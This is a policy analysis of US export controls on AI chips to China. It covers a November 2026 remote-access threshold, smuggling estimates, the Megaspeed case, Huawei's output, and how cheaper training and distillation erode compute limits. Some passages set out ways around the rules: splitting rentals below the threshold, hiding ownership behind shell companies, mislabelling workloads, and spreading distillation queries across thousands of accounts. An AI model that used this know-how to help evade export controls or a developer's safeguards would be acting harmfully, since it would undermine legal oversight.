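The US licensing policy is not very coherent. A Chinese company has a better chance of getting a license to install H200s in Shenzhen than in Kuala Lumpur, although US investigators could probably inspect the chips more easily in Kuala Lumpur.

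### What 12 million TPP can do

At about 15,800 TPP each, it takes roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 760 of them would together perform:

760 × 0.4 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would take about 385 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. Even so, no developer trying to keep up with the frontier would train its main model on so few chips.

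The threshold is low compared with earlier ones. The reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order applied to clusters about 130 times as powerful. If the 879,000 chips BIS has approved for sale were all H200s, they would have more than a thousand times the computing power that a foreign data center may rent to Chinese companies without a license.

But 760 H100s could still train the protein model AlphaFold 2 in under four days, or run a finished model for many people. If that model had 100 billion active parameters and each exchange were 1,000 tokens long, the chips could handle up to about 1,500 exchanges per second at the same 40% of full speed. The rule makes it harder to create a leading model on rented chips, but it would not stop someone from renting enough of them to run a dangerous model that already existed.

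### What the rule leaves open

The threshold is based on speed and doesn't limit how long a rental lasts or how much work the chips do in total. A customer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. Fifteen rentals of 700 H100s would provide 10,500 chips, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about four weeks if they were all in one building. Spread across distant sites, they would take longer, because chips training a single model have to exchange enormous amounts of data and the connections between sites are slow. If the operators joined their sites to speed up this exchange, the sites might count as linked. Splitting is much more useful for small experiments and for inference, where each site can run its own copy of the model.

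It is less clear what happens if the customer connects the sites with its own software and each operator, unaware of the others, sees an ordinary rental below the threshold.

Another uncertainty is whether the threshold applies to each customer at a site or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to what a data center provides to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s, none of them comes near 12 million TPP, but together they exceed it, so a cautious operator would add them up.

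Proving who owns a customer may be the hardest part. BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control. A subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese wherever it is, so it is easy to classify if it discloses its parent. But a customer can hide its ownership behind a shell company, or rent through a reseller that doesn't reveal its clients. A start-up with Chinese founders and investors might really have its headquarters in Singapore, and the operator must then judge whether somebody in China controls it. Company registers often don't name the ultimate owners, so the operator has to rely on documents from the customer. Location checks in chips would not help, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

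The recommender exception creates a similar problem, because a social media company can use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. To tell the difference, the operator would need to monitor the workload or trust the customer's description of it. The exception keeps a lot of ordinary business out of the licensing system, but it also gives customers a reason to mislabel their work.

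Export controls also leave a gap inside the United States. Chinese companies can use Nvidia hardware in American data centers, and Rogelberg (2026) reports in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the Commerce Department has allowed this under both Biden and Trump. The rule applies to exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them, so it doesn't cover a chip that an American operator buys and installs in Virginia, even if everyone who uses it is in Beijing. US authorities can inspect a data center in Virginia and order it to hand over records. But if the controls are meant to keep Chinese developers from training advanced models on American chips, remote access to chips in Virginia undermines that aim as much as access to chips abroad.

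### Industry's objections

Some chip sellers have responded by going beyond the rule. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers told "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, that they would not supply them if any capacity went to Chinese firms. Their caution is understandable, because a seller risks penalties if it guesses wrong about a customer's customers, and it can easily find other buyers. The limit of 12 million TPP is therefore effectively close to zero for neoclouds that depend on these sellers.

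The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that companies delayed or canceled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business within about two weeks of the rule (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). It also suggests that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad. That would fit the threshold, which is much less of an obstacle to inference than to training.

The five added countries have their own complaints. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) warns that the rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports the government's reply that Singapore was a trusted business hub and did not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws. A local operator with no Chinese customers has a fair grievance, since it now needs a license that its American competitors in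 the same city do not.

Morrison Foerster expects major consequences for many industries and notes that companies had not anticipated some of the changes. The rule also makes assertions about whether earlier data center projects that served Chinese customers remotely were legal, which the firm considers contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions had good reason to think it was acting legally, so penalizing it now would be unfair. It would also teach companies to distrust BIS's guidance, which the new rule depends on companies following.

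The November rule took effect before the public comment period had finished, so consultation is again a weak point. The government can reasonably answer that a long warning would have let customers sign contracts and move chips in advance. That argument is weaker for technical questions, such as how to count linked sites, because operators know things about them that officials don't. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster recommends that they address the threshold and the method of adding up computing power. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold will have only 29 days after the comment deadline to obtain a license, possibly before BIS answers any comments.

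## Smuggling, Chinese chips and the gap in computing power

Chip controls hold back a Chinese developer only if it can't get enough compute another way. Chinese companies have four sources: chips they import under license, smuggled chips, chips they rent abroad, and chips made in China. When the US government restricts one source, buyers can turn to another.

Researchers compare the four by converting every chip into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's B200, for example, counts as about 2.5 H100s because it performs that many times as many operations per second. The estimates below come from Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch estimated smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026) and later studied the output of Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer.

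| Source of compute | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200 imports | About 40,000 (Grunewald) | December 2025 to November 2026 |
| Diverted chips | 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million (Epoch AI) | Through 2025 |
| Rented capacity abroad | No separate figure; with diverted chips, almost half of China's total (Grunewald) | November 2026 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 (Epoch AI) | 2026 |

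The figures cover different periods, so they cannot be added together. Licensed imports used to be larger. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier limits. Before the US government restricted it in April 2025, Chinese companies had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

Epoch's central estimate is that diverted chips made up about a third of all the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025. If this estimate and Grunewald's are both right, Chinese companies rent nearly as much compute abroad as they have smuggled in.

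### Counting smuggled chips

One of Epoch's two methods for estimating smuggling starts with chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch listed the cases in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected diversion. The second adjustment causes most of the uncertainty, because Epoch considered detection rates from 10% to 80%. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, for example, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

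The other method starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the number of vendors, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The central estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the first method.

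Two earlier estimates are broadly similar to Epoch's but not fully independent of it. Grunewald and a colleague at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch used much of the same approach to count sales inside China. If the original estimate of a typical vendor's sales is wrong, all three totals are off.

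SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026). Using its model of where AI chips are made and sent, the firm estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, that would be 1.5 million H100s, near the top of Epoch's range. The estimates may not conflict, because Epoch stopped counting at the end of 2025, while SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026 without saying what period it covers. SemiAnalysis also gave no range, and it sells access to the model, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

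It has since published some supporting evidence from trade statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this mismatch is innocent, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the figures include ordinary servers that need no license. But servers connected with the Malaysian and Indonesian routes averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far too high for ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis puts the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be around 220,000 chips.

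An average price doesn't prove what was in any particular server, but reporters have traced some of the hardware directly. Bloomberg traced one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips to the server maker Gigabyte, according to *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On December 3, 2026, he told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

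### Megaspeed and the delay in enforcement

The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, shows how hard it is to enforce the controls once chips have left the United States. Grunewald reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented capacity to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. In 2024, US officials began investigating whether it had also helped Chinese customers get restricted chips, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026).

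In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed, one of its large customers, at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. But two of the eight data center operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Because Nvidia was investigating its own customer, even an accurate count was unlikely to end the suspicion.

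The government was also slow to act. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce then reportedly delayed a decision on the Entity List for months, although Bessent and others wanted it to act.

BIS finally listed Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on November 23, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that sellers now need a license to supply them with anything covered by US export rules, and that BIS will presume denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion without saying that any had occurred. Because it didn't need to prove smuggling before acting, its long delay is harder to justify. The Justice Department is now leading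 a criminal investigation. The listing makes it difficult for Megaspeed to buy more chips but doesn't recover any that have already reached China.

Sellers could catch some cases earlier. Grunewald finds that in most alleged cases, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear business use for. One Bangkok firm reportedly received $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Sellers can at least ask customers where they plan to install the chips, though Huang argues in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company alone can stop smuggling, which seems fair for chips that pass through several owners.

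Smugglers also use several routes. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips were reaching China through university purchases as well as through Southeast Asia. More inspections in Malaysia would do little to stop universities from buying chips through other routes.

### What Chinese factories can supply

Chinese factories are far from being able to replace the smuggled chips, which makes better enforcement matter more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. After adjusting for performance, Epoch puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute.

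The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Epoch estimates that about half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead. Another 430,000 or so depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile is running out, and if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times China's domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

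Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips around the world in September 2026 because Chinese buyers already wanted more than it could make, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

The shortage is also visible at individual sites. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings could use from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have only about an eighth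 of Colossus 2's computing power.

This comparison is a better guide to the largest training run each country could do in one place than to each country's total computing power, since China could have many medium-sized data centers. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus until at least 2028, even though China has plenty of electricity.

Huawei's chips are already useful for inference. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 was handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. It is less clear whether a Chinese company could train a frontier model entirely on domestic hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this question, along with a claim by the company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter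 model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Huawei's chips prove adequate for running models but poor for training them, export controls might delay a dangerous Chinese model but do little to limit its use afterwards.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium compares two US policy scenarios by their effect on the compute gap, which it defines as the compute installed in the United States relative to all the compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent chips through large US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the government enforces the controls on smuggling and remote access and also withdraws the H200 licenses. Rhodium models each scenario with both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production.

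| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement produces a larger gap in every case, but its effect depends heavily on how quickly Chinese chip production grows. Assuming the United States has the same amount of compute in 2030 under both policies, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 29% of the compute they would have had under the transactional policy if Chinese production grows slowly, and 60% if it grows quickly.

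Both scenarios also require more enforcement than the US government has managed so far. Rhodium thinks neither policy makes sense unless smuggling and unregulated renting end. A Chinese company has little reason to accept supervised access to an American cloud if it can rent the same chips elsewhere without supervision. Rhodium expects a muddle between the two scenarios, because the administration fears Chinese retaliation and advisers keep gaining and losing influence.

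### A large gap in compute and a small gap in models

The leading Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in hardware suggests. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution estimates that the US has roughly seven times as much compute, but that its models are only six to nine months ahead. Those are one writer's figures, but public rankings also suggest that the models are close. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, evaluators ranked it third on a leading capabilities index, behind two American systems.

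The compute used for leading models has historically doubled every six months. At that rate, it takes about 17 months to grow sevenfold (roughly 2.8 doublings). If a model's quality depended only on compute, the Chinese models would be about twice as far behind as Wang estimates.

Chinese models may rank closer to American ones than the gap in computing power would suggest for several reasons. A country's total compute doesn't determine the size of its largest training run, because a developer can concentrate its chips on one model. Chinese developers also use hardware that export controls were supposed to deny them. Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings indicating that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, although the company disputes the filings. Better training methods and distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs. The rankings may also understate the American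 lead, since they compare released models and American developers keep some of their strongest ones private.

Controls that raised the gap in computing power from 6 to 12 times, as in Rhodium's strict scenario, would add a delay of roughly six months, the time compute has historically taken to double. The actual delay might be shorter, since models have differed by less than the gap in compute alone would predict.

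Compute also matters after training. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly had. The same chips could instead run many AI agents doing research or hacking. A country whose models are only a few months behind could still have the compute to run far fewer copies of them.

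### Buying time or speeding self-reliance

Supporters of strict controls think a few months could matter a great deal. Rhodium traces their argument to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If AI systems can soon do this without human help, the first country to have such systems might gain a decisive lead. Anthropic and others also consider these systems dangerous enough to justify slowing down, but argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if it slows China's at the same time.

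The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, doubts that China can make up for the lost chips. It calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

Opponents, including Huang, see recursive self-improvement as a continuation of ordinary progress and worry more about long-term influence. Huang told senators that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. In their view, if Chinese companies can't buy or rent Nvidia's chips, they will spend the money on Chinese ones and help Huawei improve. Patel and colleagues, who support some restrictions, argue more specifically for renting to Chinese developers abroad. They say American companies earn the profits, and the US government can monitor what the developers do and cut off their access almost instantly, neither of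 which it can do with a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia.

This kind of influence is useful only if the government is willing to use it, and a customer that expects to lose access has good reason to look for another supplier. American hardware doesn't necessarily spread American AI either. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that data centers full of American chips also give Chinese models a way to reach users around the world.

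China has also pursued self-reliance when American chips were available. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and it has since let in few H200s. Opponents of export controls can reply that China learned from earlier US controls not to depend on American suppliers, and that a few months of looser rules would not change that.

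Rhodium's figures show how much depends on whether strict controls speed up Chinese chip production. If they do, strict enforcement should be compared, with fast Chinese growth, to a transactional policy with slow growth. Both lead to a fivefold gap in 2030, so strict enforcement would give the United States a larger lead for a few years but not at the end of the decade. If Chinese production would grow at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement keeps the advantage throughout. Epoch's analysis of Huawei supports the second possibility for the next few years, because the company's main problems are shortages of HBM and advanced chipmaking machines, which more determination and money won't solve quickly.

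Better evidence should arrive over the next few years. If Chinese output of HBM and AI chips rises well above Epoch's forecasts now that the November 2026 rule is in force, the self-reliance argument will look stronger. If output stays close to the forecasts and new Chinese models fall further behind, the controls are probably working. Epoch notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and a rising premium would suggest that buyers have few alternatives. The test of US influence is whether the government ever gets anything in return for access to its chips, such as safety tests of Chinese models.

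### Slower does not mean safer

Even a large American lead would not make Chinese models safe. Chip controls could delay a dangerous model by a year, but they do not require its developer to test it, protect its weights or restrict who uses it. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models were becoming more capable and that their behavior and security could differ from other models' in ways ordinary tests might miss. A chip shortage could increase the risk if developers saved compute by testing less.

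A delay improves safety only if people use the time well. Defenders could repair more software before attackers get a model that can exploit it, and American developers could strengthen their AI control. But an American company could also spend those months training a more dangerous model, and chip controls on China would not prevent that.

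## How cheaper training and copied models weaken limits on hardware

Limits on chips are meant to keep a developer below the amount of compute that a dangerous model needs, but that amount keeps falling as researchers find better training methods and data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. Part of the saving came from cheaper chips, which rules based on a chip's speed still cover. The rest came from training with fewer operations, and no export rule or compute threshold adjusts for that automatically.

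### How fast the requirement falls

If the compute needed for a given ability halves at regular intervals, a simple formula describes the decline:

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h)

If the compute needed for training halves every 8 months, it halves three times in two years and falls to 1/8 of today's level. If it halves every 3 months, it halves eight times over the same period and falls to 1/256.

For example, the November 2026 export rule lets a Chinese company rent about 760 H100s abroad without a license. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on those chips. Two years from now, training an equally capable model on them would take about 16 months if the compute required halves every 8 months, but only 15 days if it halves every 3 months.

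Estimates of the halving time have become shorter. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found a halving time of about 8 months. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined the results of 38 tests into a single score for each model. They used three families of Llama models, each trained in the same way at several sizes, to estimate how much ability extra compute adds, and attributed the remaining improvement in leading models to better methods. More recently, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offered a best guess that also covers the later stages of training. Of these estimates, the one with the fastest progress is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting advanced AI development.

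| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | About 3-fold | 8 months (range 5 to 14) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 months |
| Epoch AI, recent best guess | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. The highest figure also measures something slightly different, because it tracks the least compute yet used to train a model to each level of ability. That is close to what matters for the spread of dangerous capabilities, but the figure depends on subjective weights used to combine the results for different levels.

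### What OpenAI's loss record adds

The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

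*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss across 13 models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This does not imply that the halving time is now a seventh of what it was.

One reason is that more compute and better methods both reduce loss. Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that loss follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces it by roughly a constant percentage. If that percentage is 10, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 50 times as much compute with no change in methods. If OpenAI did use 50 times as much, better methods contributed nothing. If the percentage is 5, the same fall would take more than 3,000 times as much compute, and better methods probably contributed a great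 deal. To calculate a halving time, outsiders would need to know both this percentage and the compute used for each model.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. It adds that the test set was small and that models that split text into tokens differently are hard to compare.

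The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once while using more compute. This would explain the sudden change without any lasting increase in the pace of research. It fits the long flat stretch that Mowshowitz describes, but it should be clear after a few more models whether the faster decline continues.

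### Old abilities spread while new ones appear

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers afford a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each developer get better performance for the same money. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* had described the same two effects in 2020 for methods that need less data.

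Suppose training a model to be a highly skilled hacker takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the requirement falls tenfold each year. A leading company with that much compute can train such a model now. A smaller company with a tenth of the compute can do it next year, and a university with a hundredth can the year after. By then, the leading company can use the same compute to train a model that would have needed 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. It has probably discovered other abilities, including dangerous ones, that the university cannot reproduce for another two years.

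The leaders are also buying more compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. This can widen their lead, but it doesn't stop the university from eventually training the hacking model.

By this formula, a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs must wait for the requirement to halve about 3.3 times. That takes about 27 months if the requirement halves every 8 months, and 10 months if it halves every 3. A limit on hardware can therefore delay the spread of a capability, but it seldom prevents it. To prevent it, governments would have to tighten the limit as fast as methods improved, unless the capability needed a large amount of compute however good the methods became.

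How useful the delay is depends on the danger. Heim and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute capabilities. If the concern is that a rival's military AI will be better than one's own, a limit that keeps the rival a year behind helps for as long as the gap lasts. Relative capability matters little when the concern is that someone will use a model to make a pathogen, because the model can be dangerous even if others have better ones.

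The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the same methods at the same time. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers have become reluctant to publish theirs, which lengthens the delay for others. Some methods also help large training runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If this pattern continues at much larger scales, a halving time measured on frontier models overstates how quickly a small developer can catch up. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the compute used in a frontier run.

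Limits on hardware would stay effective for longer if they also slowed the search for better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the hardware used to develop each of 36 innovations behind two leading open-weight models. Half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. But this counts all innovations equally, and the most valuable may be those whose benefits appear only in large experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that compute for experiments is the main constraint on better methods, partly because this makes the model simpler. On that assumption, a shortage of chips would slow progress considerably.

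### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, lets a developer use much less compute than usual. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, a reduction of more than 30-fold, or five halvings at once. Someone still has to pay to train the original, but it doesn't have to be the company that copies it. A company that can't buy enough chips can therefore benefit from training done on chips in another country, without renting them.

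DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, and it copied general language skills rather than the ability to plan a cyberattack, so the saving for a frontier model could be quite different. Training has also become cheaper for reasons other than distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found a sixfold fall each year. Epoch AI thinks that better data in general, including text written by models, explains much of the progress usually credited to algorithms.

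A developer that keeps its weights private can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer uses the model, looking for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, and hiding the model's detailed reasoning, which is especially useful for training. These measures work best against a careless copier. A company that wants ten million answers could spread the work over 10,000 accounts for 100 days, and each account would ask only ten questions a day, which looks like ordinary use. Identity checks like the ones Anthropic requires for its security tools would make so many accounts much harder to obtain, but they would also burden millions of honest customers.

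None of this protects an open-weight model. Distillation still requires a good model that someone else has already trained. It mostly speeds up the access effect, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

### Getting more from a finished model

Compute thresholds for training are based on the assumption that a model's ability is largely fixed when training ends. Reasoning models weaken this assumption because they can produce better answers by working on a problem for longer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models initially jumped in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. These measures mostly covered mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, which allowed only five attempts and no outside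 tools.

The faster progress began when developers were increasing both reinforcement learning and the compute used for each answer, so the report can't show how much each contributed. Either would weaken a law that covered only pretraining. California and New York count reinforcement learning toward their thresholds, but no law discussed so far counts the compute that customers use after training.

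Developers can also trade off training compute against the compute used to run a model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can make a model about ten times cheaper to run at the same level of ability. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a developer could stay below a legal threshold by training with a tenth of the compute, then spend up to ten times as much on each answer to compensate. An attacker with one important target could afford this, though it would be too expensive for a popular chatbot.

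*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about a threefold drop a year. At the overall rate, a task that costs $100,000 in computing today would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 in two years.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that this danger is limited if a model needs an enormous amount of inference to become dangerous. Only large data centers can provide that much, and a government that monitors training may already be watching them.

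### Training across many small sites

Most proposals for monitoring compute focus on large data centers, so a developer who could train a frontier model across many small sites would avoid much of the monitoring.

The main obstacle to training one model across several sites is the slow connections between them. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Sending all of it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes nearly 11 minutes. If the sites had to do this after every few seconds of training, they would spend almost all their time waiting, but if they could train separately for three hours between exchanges, they would wait only about 6% of the time. But each site's copy of the model changes differently between exchanges, which can make the combined model worse.

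Barnett treats distributed training as one of the main ways around a compute threshold, but thinks it would need further technical advances before it could produce a catastrophically dangerous model. It would become easier if training required less compute, because there would be fewer sites to coordinate. Under the November rule, a Chinese company would need about fifteen rentals of 700 H100s to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, two such rentals would be enough to match that model after two years.

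Governments could respond by limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it hard for a small site to hold a large model. They could also monitor smaller clusters, ask internet providers to look for the regular, heavy traffic between sites, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. Barnett warns that capable adversaries might disguise the traffic, and that monitoring smaller clusters is harder and more intrusive.

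### What a large amount of compute still buys

Defenders of compute governance can reply that training a model is only part of what makes it dangerous. Barnett estimates that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run one copy. Running a million copies would therefore still take a vast number of chips.

This matters most for automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) represents the AI contribution as a number of effective researchers:

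N = K × C^γ

K is the amount of inference compute, C is the model's capability, and γ determines how much that capability counts. If a company with 1,000 chips perfectly copies the model of a company with 100,000 similar chips, C is the same for both, but the larger company has 100 times as many effective researchers. It also has more chips for testing their ideas, which would matter even more if experiments are the main constraint on progress.

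The reply is convincing for competition between countries or companies and for attacks that need many agents working at once, but it is much weaker for harm that a single copy of a model could cause. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only a few chips for a few days.

Automated research could also shorten the delay for everyone else. If the larger company uses its effective researchers to find training methods that need less compute, and those methods leak or others rediscover them, the halving time falls for the smaller company too. The leader would still benefit from having more compute, but the amount needed to reproduce any given dangerous model would fall faster.

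### Changing what the thresholds measure

The most direct fix is to lower compute thresholds as training requires less compute. To keep covering the same level of ability, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall after two years to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ if the compute required halves every 8 months, or to 4 × 10²³ if it halves every 3 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the related point that the amount of compute under monitoring must either grow over time or be large from the start.

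Writing a fixed rate into law would be unwise because the estimates of h disagree so much. A halving time of 12 months would require cutting the threshold fourfold in two years, and one of 2 months would require cutting it more than 4,000-fold. Regular reviews that test what models just below the threshold can do would be more reliable. Each cut also subjects more harmless models to regulation. Barnett expects compute governance to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

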